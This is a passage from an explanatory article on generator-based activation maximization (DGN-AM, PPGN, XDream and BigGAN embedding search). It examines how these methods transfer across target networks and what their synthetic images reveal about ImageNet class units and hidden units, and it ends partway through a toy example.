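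Nguyen and colleagues attribute PPGN's image quality partly to how G was trained. An ordinary adversarial generator can leave out whole kinds of image and still fool its discriminator. G had to reconstruct every training photograph from its code, so it was less likely to leave out the difficult ones. They also think it helps that the codes come from a classifier trained with labels, and suggest testing this by replacing the codes with random features or simple statistical summaries.

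If they are right about G, the missing variety probably comes mostly from the search. G can draw many volcanoes given the codes of many volcano photographs, but the class step moves toward codes that make the classifier more confident. One could test this by reconstructing a set of volcano photographs and comparing the MS-SSIM of the reconstructions with that of the PPGN samples. If the reconstructions were nearly as varied as the photographs, G would not be what is limiting the variety.

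## Using the same generator with a different target network

The generator G can be paired with a new target network without retraining, because the search only needs the gradient of the target's output with respect to the image. Nguyen and colleagues tried this in 2016 with networks that differed from CaffeNet in their training images, their architecture or both:

| Target network | Training images | Architecture | Result |
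|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | Same as the encoder | Best images |
| AlexNet for scenes | MIT Places | Nearly the same | Realistic, recognizable scenes |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 22 layers | Worse |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 50 layers | Worse still |
| Action recognition network | UCF-101 videos | Heavily modified CaffeNet | Decent, but less sharp than the scenes |

They judged all of these results by eye. New photographs caused little trouble, but new architectures did.

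### New photographs, same architecture

The AlexNet for scenes was trained on 2.5 million photographs to recognize 205 types of place, and it labels 50.1% of images correctly. Using G with this network produced recognizable images of ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas. G also worked for the network's hidden units. PPGN later produced realistic images for the same network, including alleys and hotel rooms.

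Nguyen and colleagues describe these as types of image that were not in G's training data. G was not trained on the Places photographs or their categories, but many ImageNet photographs show rooms and streets behind the labelled object, so G had probably learned to generate most of what a hotel room contains. Nguyen and colleagues explain the result similarly, saying that fc6 features are general enough to cover a broad range of natural images. The test therefore supports reusing G for other photographs, but not for X-rays or line drawings.

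### New architectures, same photographs

GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same ImageNet photographs as CaffeNet and classify them more accurately. The correct label is among the top five predictions for 88.9% of images with GoogLeNet and 93.3% with ResNet-50, compared with about 80% with CaffeNet. Their preferred images still looked worse than CaffeNet's, so poor accuracy in the target network does not explain the difference.

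Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the target network's architecture differs from that of the encoder, CaffeNet. CaffeNet supplied both the codes and the feature loss used to train G, so G may leave out details that matter to ResNet-50 but not to CaffeNet. GoogLeNet's design is closer to CaffeNet's than ResNet-50's is, which fits the order of the results.

The other explanation is depth, because the gradient may deteriorate on its way back through the target's layers. This fits the order equally well, since ResNet-50 is also the deepest of the three. Depth would have to distort the gradient's direction, because a larger step size would compensate if the gradient only became smaller.

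Poorly chosen settings could also contribute. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that networks of different depths often need different settings to give their best images.

Training a second generator on ResNet-50's features would help to separate the effect of the target network's distance from the generator's training network from the effect of its depth. Researchers could pair each generator with each target network, tune all four combinations equally, and ask people to rate the images without knowing which combination produced them. If distance is the cause, each network's images should look best with its own generator. If depth is the cause, ResNet-50's images should look worse than CaffeNet's with either generator. The 2016 paper does not include this experiment.

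Some later evidence comes from neuroscience, where gradients are unavailable because nobody knows a living brain's wiring in enough detail. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) used artificial networks to test a search method designed for that situation. The method uses a genetic algorithm to choose codes for Dosovitskiy and Brox's fc6 generator. Each round generates 20 images, measures the unit's activation for each, and uses those activations to propose new codes. A search uses 10,000 images in total.

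The tests covered 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, including ResNets with 152 and 269 layers. In nearly every layer, the synthetic images typically activated the units more strongly than any of 1.4 million ImageNet images did. The exceptions were the early layers of two Inception networks (successors of GoogLeNet). For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, the synthetic image reached an activation of 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best photograph.

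G can thus produce strong stimuli for networks very unlike CaffeNet. This weakens the distance explanation only slightly, because strong stimuli can be unrecognizable, and Xiao and Kreiman measured activation rather than image quality. However, their method provides a simple test of the depth explanation. If images found without gradients looked as good for ResNet-50 as for CaffeNet, the gradients would be the likely cause of the difference in quality.

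### Action recognition in videos

The UCF-101 dataset contains 13,320 videos of people performing 101 kinds of action. The network in the table classifies each frame separately and averages the scores over the video, so a single image can serve as a preferred stimulus. Both the architecture and the subject matter differ from CaffeNet and ImageNet, so it is unclear which difference makes the images less sharp. Nguyen and colleagues suggest either could, since ImageNet photographs mostly centre on objects rather than on people doing things.

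The same generator also produced 160-frame videos for LRCN, a model that passes the features of each frame to a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. The videos were sensible but not as good as the best still images, and they jumped between unrelated frames of the same activity.

The jumps suggested that LRCN makes little use of frame order, but they are weak evidence on their own because G generates still images and does not model motion. The authors then tested LRCN without G by shuffling the frames of real videos, and its classifications did not change substantially. This result is more informative for LRCN than it would be for the single-frame network, whose average is the same in any order. The authors give no figures for the change, and LRCN may still combine information from several frames without using their order. The authors suggest retraining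 LRCN to learn how real frames follow one another.

### Images that match a caption

The target of the search can be a whole sentence. For PPGN, Nguyen and colleagues attached a version of LRCN that writes captions for images. It learned from MS COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and its input is the softmax output of an AlexNet. The user supplies a caption, and the search raises its log probability,

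log p(caption | x) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, x)

where wₜ is the t-th word. Each word contributes its own gradient, and the search follows their sum.

Many captions gave reasonable images. The images for a red car and a blue car differed, as did those for "oranges" and "a pile of oranges". The method also handled "tarmac", "silhouette" and "woman", none of which is an ImageNet class. But the images were worse than those generated for classes, and captions about people or giraffes often failed. The paper notes that ImageNet has no such categories, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the method succeeded with "woman" and "tarmac". Some images were unrecognizable even though the captioner gave the requested caption a high score.

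The paper suggests three causes:

- A caption has 10 to 15 words, and their gradients may conflict.
- The captioner is easy to fool, so the search may need a further prior linking image features to language.
- AlexNet and the captioner together form a deep model, which may impair the gradient.

The captioner may be easier to fool because it receives only AlexNet's 1,000 class probabilities. It cannot distinguish two images with the same probabilities, so an image could score well for "giraffe" by producing the probabilities that giraffe photographs usually produce, without containing anything like a giraffe.

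One apparent failure revealed a fault in the captioner. When the requested caption was "A bird is sitting on a branch", DGN-AM produced branches and trees but no birds. To check whether G had failed to draw the bird, Nguyen and colleagues used Photoshop to erase the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The captioner's output still mentioned a bird. It had apparently learned to associate branches with birds, though the test does not show whether the bias lies in its language part or its image part.

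Other researchers extended DGN-AM to control where things appear in an image. They used a segmentation network, which labels every region of an image, as the target and searched for an image whose labels would match a chosen map. One map specified a building on grass under a blue sky.

### Filling in a missing patch

Inpainting keeps the usual classifier but adds a second condition, that part of the image must match a real photograph. Nguyen and colleagues removed a randomly placed patch of 100 × 100 pixels from a 227 × 227 photograph, about a fifth of its area. The user names the class, such as "volcano", and PPGN searches for a code as before. At every step, however, the image becomes

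x = M ⊙ G(h) + (1 − M) ⊙ x_real

where x_real is the photograph, M is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The classifier thus receives the real photograph with G's current attempt in the gap. Because the surrounding pixels are fixed, only changes inside the patch can affect the class probability.

This usually put a suitable object in the gap but often left visible edges. The authors attribute the edges to the lack of local detail in fc6 codes. The update also gives G little reason to match the surroundings, since it discards whatever G draws there. A variant called PPGN-context therefore also lowers

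‖(1 − M) ⊙ (x_real − G(h))‖²

which measures how far G's own version of the surroundings is from the photograph. When implementing this, one has to use G(h) before pasting in the real pixels, or the difference will always be zero.

PPGN-context blended in better. Compared with the automatic fill tool in Photoshop CS6, it often matched the local texture less well but in many cases restored objects better, such as a bell pepper or a junco (a small bird). PPGN has an advantage on objects because the user tells it what is missing. "Plug & Play Generative Networks" concludes that the model understands what a junco is rather than merely memorizing pictures. The results show that G and the classifier can fit a plausible bird into a given scene, but a few examples chosen for display cannot rule out that parts of the fill resemble training photographs.

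### Reusing the generator or training a new one

Repeating G's million training updates for every target network takes a lot of compute. For a target that classifies photographs, the existing generator with retuned step sizes is a sensible first choice. If the target's architecture is close to CaffeNet's, there is little reason to retrain G.

Retraining the generator could mean using different images or a different encoder. Xiao and Kreiman tested the first option by training the fc6 generator on Places365, a larger set of scene photographs with 365 categories. This generator and the ImageNet version reached similar activations on classifiers trained on either dataset. New photographs therefore seem to add little, at least to activation. There is a stronger reason to retrain for images that are not photographs, if enough of them are available.

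If the target's architecture is very different from the original encoder's and the reused generator gives poor images, it may be worth using the target as the encoder and training G to invert its features. Whether this would help depends on whether the poor images come from the difference between the architectures or from the target's depth, so the retraining could take a lot of computation without improving the images.

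Comparing several networks is also difficult because a shared generator may make the networks most like CaffeNet look as if they had learned clearer features. If each network has its own generator, differences between the pictures may come from the generators instead. A shared generator at least keeps the bias the same for every network, but Nguyen and colleagues listed fair comparison between architectures as an open problem in 2019.

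*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) used XDream, with a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, to search for the preferred images of units in an untrained network. Because the target network had not been trained, any realistic detail in these images has to come from the generator. The study also estimated each unit's preferred pattern without a generator, by adding up thousands of random blobs weighted by the unit's response to each. These estimates are cruder, but they provide a check on the generated images.

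### Replacing the generator with BigGAN

By 2019 there were much better image generators. BigGAN, an adversarially trained generator for ImageNet's classes, takes two inputs: a class embedding c, which is a list of 128 numbers learned for each class, and a random list z of 140 numbers, which varies the image. Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, kept BigGAN's weights fixed and searched for a new embedding that maximizes

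average over z of log P(y | G(c, z))

where P is a classifier's probability for the target class y. Nguyen was one of the authors. Each search ran for 200 steps and drew 20 new values of z every 20 steps.

Because the embedding has to work for many values of z, one search yields a set of varied images. Afterwards, BigGAN can produce each new image in a single pass, whereas PPGN needs many steps per image. Finding five embeddings took at most an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $3. Retraining BigGAN would take 15 days on eight processors and cost about $8,800, according to the paper.

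To test the method on new classes, they randomly chose 50 classes from Places365 and used a ResNet-18 trained on that dataset as the classifier. The baseline was whichever ImageNet class came closest, such as "quilt" for "hotel room". FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better:

| Images | FID | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real Places365 photographs | – | 57% |
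| BigGAN, closest ImageNet class | 53.15 | 17% |
| BigGAN, optimized embedding | 41.25 | 49% |

The quilt images mostly showed beds with blankets, and the new embedding turned them into bedrooms with lamps and windows. The same ResNet-18 appears to have both guided the search and scored the results, which would explain part of the accuracy gain. The FID average also seems to contain a copying error, since two of its five runs have exactly the same FID and Inception score as an average from a different experiment in the paper. The other three runs have an average FID of 43.2, which is still clearly better than the baseline.

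BigGAN's images were much less varied for about 50 ImageNet classes than for the rest, and its images for "window screen" were unrecognizable patterns. Replacing that class's embedding was enough to produce recognizable window screens, so in that case the generator could generate such images but had learned a poor embedding for the class.

Li and colleagues also compared four target networks on 30 ImageNet classes: AlexNet, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel noise. They saw no substantial differences between the resulting images. AlexNet and ResNet-50 had almost the same FID, at 46.85 and 47.23. Inception-v3 did better, at 31.62, but FID relies on an Inception network.

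The drop in quality from CaffeNet to ResNet-50 did not recur with BigGAN, which suggests that a deep target need not spoil the images. But BigGAN produces realistic images for most embeddings near those it learned, so it may hide differences between the target networks, as well as weaknesses in the gradient that the fc6 generator would expose. This is no drawback for making pictures of hotel rooms, and Li and colleagues wanted better and more varied pictures, not an understanding of how the classifiers work. But someone comparing AlexNet with ResNet-50 would learn little from two sets of images that look the same.

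## What the images showed about ImageNet classes and hidden units

Most findings from DGN-AM and PPGN concern CaffeNet, AlexNet and an AlexNet trained on scenes, the networks that gave the clearest images. Each synthetic image shows that a unit responds strongly to that picture, but not whether photographs of the same thing would also activate it. Nguyen and colleagues checked only some of their findings with photographs.

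### Whole objects or local cues

A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, and a few local cues could be enough. Yellow paint with a black stripe may distinguish school buses from the 999 other classes. In 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suspected that networks trained with labels often learn only such cues, mainly colours and textures, and ignore an object's overall structure. They suspected this after seeing how confidently a network classified fooling images.

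By 2016 Nguyen and colleagues had changed their minds. The DGN-AM image for "table lamp" shows a single centred lamp with a shade and a base, and they concluded from such images that even CaffeNet's last layer captures a great deal of detail and overall structure. They drew the same conclusion in their paper on multifaceted feature visualization that year, using images made by searching over pixels.

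These two results are not fully independent, because photographs influenced the layout in both searches. The multifaceted method starts from an average of real photographs, and G learned to generate images by training on ImageNet. To find out how much G contributes, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on altered images, as the next section describes.

Even if G contributed nothing, a whole lamp in the image would not prove that the unit responds strongly only to whole lamps. A unit that adds up local cues would also respond strongly, because a whole lamp contains all the cues. One could test this by cutting photographs of lamps into tiles, shuffling the tiles and measuring how far the activation falls, but neither paper reports this test on the ordinary CaffeNet. The fooling images show that local patterns can be enough for a high score, but they don't show that structure adds nothing.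 A unit could respond to loose parts and respond more strongly when the parts are in the right places.

### Classes with nearly the same image

Nguyen and colleagues looked through the images for all 1,000 class units and found many pairs they could hardly tell apart, such as hartebeest and impala, or baboon and macaque. To check whether G was unable to generate the differences, they took four pairs of similar classes and compared each unit's synthetic images with the four training photographs that activate it most.

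Photographs of the two classes in each pair were about as similar to each other as the synthetic images were. Where the photographs differed, the synthetic images usually differed in the same way. Impalas had longer horns and yellower skin than hartebeests in both sets of images, and bullfrogs had darker, rougher skin than tree frogs. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both. The photographs therefore support this finding, at least for the four pairs, although the researchers who compared the images knew which class each one belonged to.

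These images also maximize the logit, and features shared by two kinds of antelope raise the logits of both classes. The network may therefore be able to tell the animals apart even if their images are nearly identical.

Lookalike classes may also explain why the images for the 15 classes that CaffeNet recognizes worst looked as good as those for the 15 it recognizes best. The group suggests that accuracy is low for the worst 15 because ImageNet contains pairs that the network confuses, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "tiger cat" and "tiger". A count of the wrong labels that CaffeNet gives to photographs of these classes would confirm this, but the paper does not include one.

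### Swimming trunks during training

The group also trained a CaffeNet from scratch, saved a copy every 10,000 updates and ran DGN-AM on each copy. The images were blurry at first and became clearer as accuracy rose, mainly during the first 200,000 updates. Features in the lower layers tended to settle earlier than in the higher layers.

For the "swimming trunks" unit, the early images showed people against a blue ocean. At around 300,000 updates, the images gradually changed to show the trunks themselves. The network may have first learned a cue that often accompanies trunks in photographs and only later learned to recognize the trunks.

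G cannot have caused this change, because the same G generated the images for every copy. But the evidence comes from one unit in one training run, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report a check with real images. Anyone with the saved copies could easily do one by running two sets of photographs through each copy, one of swimmers whose trunks are under water and one of trunks on a plain background. If the interpretation is right, the unit's response to the second set should rise relative to its response to the first as training proceeds.

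Image quality also fell when a network had too little data to learn from. The group trained two more networks on small random parts of ImageNet until they labelled every training image correctly, and gave all three networks the same number of updates:

| Share of ImageNet used | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20.2% | Recognizable, but worse |
| 25% | 100% | 31.5% | Recognizable, but worse |
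| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% | Best |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that image quality reflects validation accuracy to some extent. This can hold only among networks of the same design, since the more accurate ResNet-50 produced worse images than CaffeNet. The three networks also differ in how many different photographs they were trained on, which could affect the images directly.

### Canonical and other views

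Many class images do not show a whole object. In a random selection of 120 images for class units, dogs often appear as patches of fur instead of animals standing on four legs. In other images, a school bus sits off to one side. Nguyen and colleagues call a standard view of the whole object "canonical", and they asked whether DGN-AM was failing to produce such views or the units had learned something else.

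They chose five classes whose images were not canonical: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. They then went through these steps:

1. They moved all the canonical training photographs of each class into a new class of its own. "School bus" thus became one class of canonical buses and another with the remaining bus photographs.
2. They enlarged each of the ten resulting classes to about 1,300 images, the size of an ordinary ImageNet class, by adding altered copies of its photographs.
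3. They put the ten classes back among the other 995 and trained a new network to distinguish all 1,005.
4. They ran DGN-AM on the ten units and compared nine synthetic images for each with nine random training photographs of its class.

The units for canonical photographs produced synthetic images of an entire bus with wheels and windows, a terrier standing on its feet, and a tabby standing and facing the viewer. The units for the remaining photographs produced the same kind of images as before, such as close-ups of fur.

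Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many of the original training photographs were canonical, both for these five classes and for five whose images often showed a canonical view:

| Usually not canonical | Canonical photographs | Often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
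| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

They conclude that a unit's images lack a canonical view when the photographs it learned from are too diverse to have one. The counts fit this well for school buses and bramblings. Cups and joysticks are harder to explain, because their shares of canonical photographs differ by only one percentage point, or about 13 photographs in a class of 1,300, yet only one of the two units produced images with a canonical view. The share of canonical photographs therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Which photographs activate the unit most may matter more, since DGN-AM tends to reproduce that kind. If close-ups of cups activate the "cup" unit more than whole cups do, the search will produce close-ups however many whole cups the class contains. One could check this by comparing the original unit's activations for close-ups and whole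 cups.

The experiment rules out a gap in what G can produce as the cause of the odd images from the original network, because G can draw a whole bus and a standing terrier, and the search can find the codes for them. The training photographs confirm that the new images match what each unit learned.

The result from splitting the classes is weaker evidence about the original units, because the split changed the task. The new network had to tell canonical buses from other buses, which the original network never had to do, so learning the view itself became useful. The canonical bus class also had only about 26 original photographs (2% of 1,300), so each one had to supply around 50 training images. A unit could learn many details of those photographs that would not apply to buses in general.

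### Several kinds of image for one class

A unit can respond to images that have little in common visually. Neuroscientists once found a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to pictures of her in costume and to her printed name. Nguyen and colleagues call each such kind of image a facet, and they designed multifaceted feature visualization to make a separate picture for each facet. For a class unit, it works like this:

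1. Run all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record their fc7 activations.
2. Reduce each list of 4,096 activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most.
3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
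6. Start an ordinary pixel search from each average, with a total variation penalty.

Averaging 15 photographs worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200. The researchers describe automatically finding the true number of facets as an open problem.

The images for a single class could show very different facets of it. Those for "movie theater" showed rows of seats in front of a stage, and the front of the building by day and by night. Those for "bow tie" showed a tie on a white background, people wearing bow ties and cats wearing bow ties. Those for "grocery store" showed shelves of produce, a cashier and the building seen from the car park. Two of the grocery images looked so much like fruit displays that the network labelled them "custard apple" and "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store".

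The search for each of these facets starts from a cluster of real images, so the facets are not independent discoveries. The map of photographs already separates buildings from interiors, and anyone with the photographs can find that variety there. A synthetic image is more informative when it differs from its starting point, because the search then kept some things and replaced others.

When the search for "bell pepper" started from stuffed or cut-open peppers, for instance, it tended to produce whole peppers. The unit may not respond to stuffing. But whole peppers are far more common in the training photographs, and their shiny skin appears in both kinds of picture, so the search may produce them even if the unit responds to stuffing. The search for "fishing reel" started from a picture of a fish on grass and added more fish instead of a reel, which suggests that fish help activate the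 unit. Photographs of fish without reels, and of stuffed peppers with the stuffing painted out, would test both interpretations, but the paper reports neither test.

PPGN produces variety without starting from photographs. Its volcanoes also had smoke plumes ranging from white through black to fiery orange, and its pool tables stood in rooms of different designs. The multifaceted images of pool tables had included close-ups of balls on green felt, a table on a white background and tables in dark rooms. Every image in the volcano and pool table collections passed the 0.97 filter, so each kind of picture activates the class unit strongly relative to the other class units.

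Real photographs of volcanoes were still much more varied than the PPGN images, so the PPGN images give only a lower bound on the range of images that a class unit responds to. The unit may also respond to kinds of volcano that PPGN never produces.

### Hidden units from layer to layer

Hidden units are harder to interpret than class units because they have no labels. Earlier work had found that units in the low layers respond to corners and textures, and that units in the middle layers respond to single objects such as faces and chairs. Images for hidden units in the fully connected layers looked alien. DGN-AM might have failed on hidden units because its generator, G, had learned from the codes of full-sized photographs. A hidden unit's preferred pattern may be small and may not resemble any object.

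Multifaceted feature visualization offers a comparison. For each hidden unit, it clusters the 1,000 images or image patches that activate the unit most, out of the 50,000 validation photographs. In conv1 and conv2, a unit's facets looked the same. From conv3 upwards they differed, at first slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. Nguyen and colleagues picked the published examples by hand to show this variety, so we cannot judge from them how common it is.

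They then ran DGN-AM on the same copy of CaffeNet and put two of its images beside two from the multifaceted method for units in all eight layers. The two methods often agreed about what a unit detects, and DGN-AM's colours and textures were more realistic, although only the multifaceted searches started from averages of photographs. Because the methods use different priors, a feature that appears with both is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. Photographs support the comparison indirectly, through those starting averages.

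Faces were the main exception. DGN-AM drew human and animal faces poorly for units in conv4, conv5 and fc6, so someone with only these images might not recognize a face detector. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is the discriminator used to train this G, which was poorly suited to penalizing misplaced parts such as eyes. PPGN later produced recognizable faces with a new G and a different discriminator, which fits this explanation, but the search method also changed.

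### Blended objects in fc6 and fc7

In the fully connected hidden layers, many images combine things that do not belong together. Unit 22 in fc6 produced what looks like a turtle in goggles, a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver. Another fc6 unit produced a yellow dog mixed with a bathtub. The starting image made little difference. Searches for unit 22 still ended with the turtle in goggles when they started from averages of human faces or cars. DGN-AM produced similar blends for CaffeNet, and also for fc6 and fc7 of the AlexNet trained on scenes.

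For unit 22, Nguyen and colleagues also looked at real photographs. The 15 that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, which suggests that the unit detects "something underwater". But the clusters from its top 1,000 photographs also included bells, human faces and trucks. The photographs confirm that the unit responds to very different things, though they don't show what those things have in common.

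To find out what the unit responds to, the group used deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that trace a unit's activation back to the pixels of a photograph. The deconvolution results were too noisy to read. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the outlines of sharks, divers and turtles, but also of a bell, human heads and car wheels. The unit might therefore respond to a round outline, vaguely like a pair of goggles, whatever the object is.

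Several explanations remained:

- The unit represents an abstract idea such as "something underwater".
- It responds to a simple shape that many objects share.
- It is one part of a distributed code, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units and no single unit has a clear meaning.
- The clusters were impure, and better clustering would have separated the turtles from the divers.

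Activation maximization could also produce a blend. Suppose a unit gains 5 from turtle features and 5 from diver features. A photograph of either one gives an activation of 5, but an image that combines the two can reach 10. The search will then make a turtle with goggles even if there were none in the training images. The blend correctly shows that both sets of features raise the activation, but it doesn't imply that the unit specifically detects the combination. The separate photographs are a better guide here to what the unit normally responds to than the strongest synthetic image.

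Class units in fc8 mixed fewer concepts than hidden units. The facets of "restaurant" were dining rooms by day and night and plates of food, all parts of one concept. Even so, the photographs that activated the "ostrich" unit included leopards and lizards. When the search began from an average of such pictures, it usually still produced ostriches. Synthetic images can thus make a class unit look more selective than it is on real photographs.

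### Object detectors in a scene network

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that a network trained only to recognize scenes also learns to detect objects, without object labels. This makes sense because scenes consist of objects, and a bed, for example, is good evidence of a bedroom.

Their method slides a small patch across a photograph, covering one part at a time, and records how far the unit's activation drops. Combining these drops gives the region that caused the response. People then look at the highlighted regions from several photographs and describe what the regions have in common.

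Nguyen and colleagues ran DGN-AM on conv5 units in the same scene network and placed the results beside these highlighted photographs and their labels. The synthetic images matched the labels, and other units in the layer produced water towers and fountains. This comparison is the strongest confirmation from real images for any of the hidden-unit findings, because the covering patch also tests which part of a photograph matters. It would have been stronger if people had labelled the synthetic images without seeing the existing labels, since a vague shape is easier to recognize as a lighthouse when the word "lighthouse" is printed below it.

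People who saw the highlighted photographs labeled unit 106 a detector of television screens. DGN-AM's synthetic images seemed to add information, because they also showed people on the screens. Nguyen and colleagues later cited this as a case where synthetic images reveal more than photographs do.

The images show that the unit responds strongly to a screen with a person on it, but it is less clear whether the person adds to the response. Television screens in photographs often show people, so G may draw a person on the screen just as it may draw grass under a lawn mower. The paper reports no test with real images. Comparing the unit's activation on photographs of blank screens, screens showing people, and people with no screen would separate the possibilities. If blank screens and screens showing people give the same activation, G probably added the people.

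These images are also not enough to justify calling a unit a "detector". A unit that detects screens should respond to most screens and to little else, but both methods show only what activates the unit most. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several measures of how selective hidden units are, mainly in AlexNet, and questions whether such units should be called detectors.

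### Text, faces and windows in conv5

PPGN needs the log probability of a class at each step, and hidden units have no class probabilities. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* solves this with a softmax across channels. Conv5 applies 256 learned filters at every position on a grid, and each filter's output forms one channel. "Unit 196" is the filter with that number, taken at one chosen position. Its stand-in for a class probability is

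p₁₉₆ = exp(a₁₉₆) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

where j runs over all 256 channels at that position. The sum leaves out other positions, so copies of the same filter elsewhere on the grid do not count as rivals.

This makes the search look for images in which unit 196 dominates the other channels, rather than images that maximize its activation. If its activation is 12 and all the other channels are at zero, p₁₉₆ is 0.998. If one other channel has an activation of 10, p₁₉₆ falls to 0.88 and the image fails the 0.97 filter, although unit 196 responds as strongly as before. The images can therefore miss facets that the unit shares with another channel, and they can include pictures that activate the unit only moderately but activate the other channels even less. Training applied the softmax to the 1,000 classes and did not require the conv5 activations to behave like the logits of competing answers, so p₁₉₆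 is not a probability that the network learned.

Yosinski and colleagues had already identified unit 243 in AlexNet's conv5 layer as a text detector in 2015. The PPGN group collected 400 images for this unit in the same way as for volcanoes and found them much more varied than those from earlier methods. The result agrees with the earlier finding but adds no specific facet that could be checked.

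Yosinski and colleagues had also identified unit 196 as a face detector. For this unit, PPGN produced human faces from various angles, with and without hats, as well as masks and dog faces. The range across species is credible because the earlier work had found a face unit that responded to both human and lion faces. Some other images barely resembled faces. One kind looked like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch, and another showed houses whose windows looked like eye sockets.

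Nguyen and colleagues present the houses as an unexpected facet and suggest that such findings could help predict a network's mistakes. A face detector could plausibly respond to windows, since two dark patches side by side may be much of what activates it. But the paper does not report running photographs of houses through the network, so this is the least supported of the PPGN findings about hidden units. The softmax adds doubt because a house could pass the filter by leaving the other channels inactive. Testing the finding would require measuring unit 196's raw activation on photographs of houses with two windows side by side, the same photographs with one window painted out, and ordinary photographs of faces.

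## Testing how much of an image comes from the generator

What a DGN-AM or PPGN image shows depends on three things:

- The unit's gradient determines which changes to the image raise the activation.
- The generator's range limits the search to images that G can produce, and G produces some of them more readily than others.
- The choice of settings matters too, because Nguyen and colleagues kept the settings that gave the best-looking images.

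An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems compares choosing settings by appearance to trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. If researchers adjust a method until its images make sense to people, the images cannot confirm that the units learned features people can understand. The essay discusses other visualization methods, but the argument also applies to DGN-AM. However, Nguyen and colleagues describe choosing settings for each generator, not for each unit, so the choice can make all the images look more natural but can't explain why one unit's image shows a lamp and another's shows a bird.

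It is harder to separate what G contributes from what the unit contributes.

### The objection to learned priors

*Feature Visualization* arranges methods by how strongly they constrain the image, from an unconstrained search, which finds meaningless noise, to looking through a dataset. Learned priors such as G are close to the dataset end, because searching under a strong model of photographs is similar to searching through photographs. Stronger constraints give more realistic images that better reflect how the network works in practice, but those images may contain things that merely correlate with what the unit responds to. A learned prior can therefore bring back an ambiguity that synthesis was meant to remove, such as whether a unit responds to the grass under a lawn mower.

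Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, make the same objection, calling it a key drawback of priors based on adversarial generators or autoencoders.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues concede that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading images and that the field needs rigorous ways to evaluate them. In their defence, they cite a 2016 experiment in which they tested for this problem and found that the generator, G, was surprisingly good at producing unrealistic images.

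### Networks trained on altered images

If G forced every image to look like a photograph, even a unit that had learned something unnatural would produce natural-looking images. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered ImageNet photographs. Each network had its own alteration:

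| Alteration | What they did to the photographs | Images for the altered classes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled quarters | Cut each one into quarters and rejoined them in random order | Cut-up objects |
| Swapped colours | Changed the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green | The same swapped colours |
| Blur | Applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 3 | Washed-out details, often without sharp textures |

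They then ran DGN-AM on units for both ordinary and altered classes, using the same generator, G, which was trained only on ordinary photographs. The images for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp details, and those for altered classes showed the alteration.

The two groups of units belong to the same network, and their images were made with the same generator. If the search settings were also the same, the difference between the images must come from what the units learned.

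The colour swap, which turns green grass blue and a blue sky red, is the most convincing case because a failed search would be unlikely to produce that change. Blur is more ambiguous, since networks early in their training also gave blurry images. But the same network gave sharp images for ordinary classes, so a general failure of the search is unlikely. The shuffled quarters were probably the easiest alteration for G to reproduce, because its discriminator could do little to penalize misplaced parts.

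These results show that G does not impose whole objects, natural colours or sharp textures on every image. Nguyen and colleagues conclude in their discussion of the experiment that the prior is not the only source of these properties. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the experiment as evidence that the global structure in their images does not come from the prior, a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

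The test relied on judging the images by eye and did not measure how much the generator, G, contributed. People could have sorted the images into ordinary and altered classes without being told which was which. Even perfect sorting would only show that the alteration was visible, and G could still have supplied much of the rest of each image.

The test also cannot reveal a unit's preference for a pattern that G cannot produce. Small changes to the code's 4,096 numbers can change an image in at most 4,096 independent ways, whereas CaffeNet's input has 154,587 values. If a unit responds most to a pattern outside G's range, the search finds the best substitute within that range, and a viewer cannot tell from the picture that it is a substitute.

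In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the colour result for debugging. Suppose a bug swaps the colour channels of every photograph before the network receives it. The network's accuracy may look normal, but the preferred images will have swapped colours. This works only if G's images enter the network after the faulty step. If they also pass through that step, images with natural colours will activate the units most, and the preferred images won't reveal the bug.

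### Units that ignore a feature

The altered-image experiment compares a unit that learned ordinary bramblings with one that learned bramblings with swapped colours. The network had to tell the two kinds apart, so training pushed both units to respond to colour. The grass under the mower raises a different problem, because the "lawn mower" unit may not respond to grass.

A toy generator shows why this matters. Let the code have three entries, each between 0 and 3, and let the image contain an amount of mower, m, and an amount of grass, g:

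m = h₁

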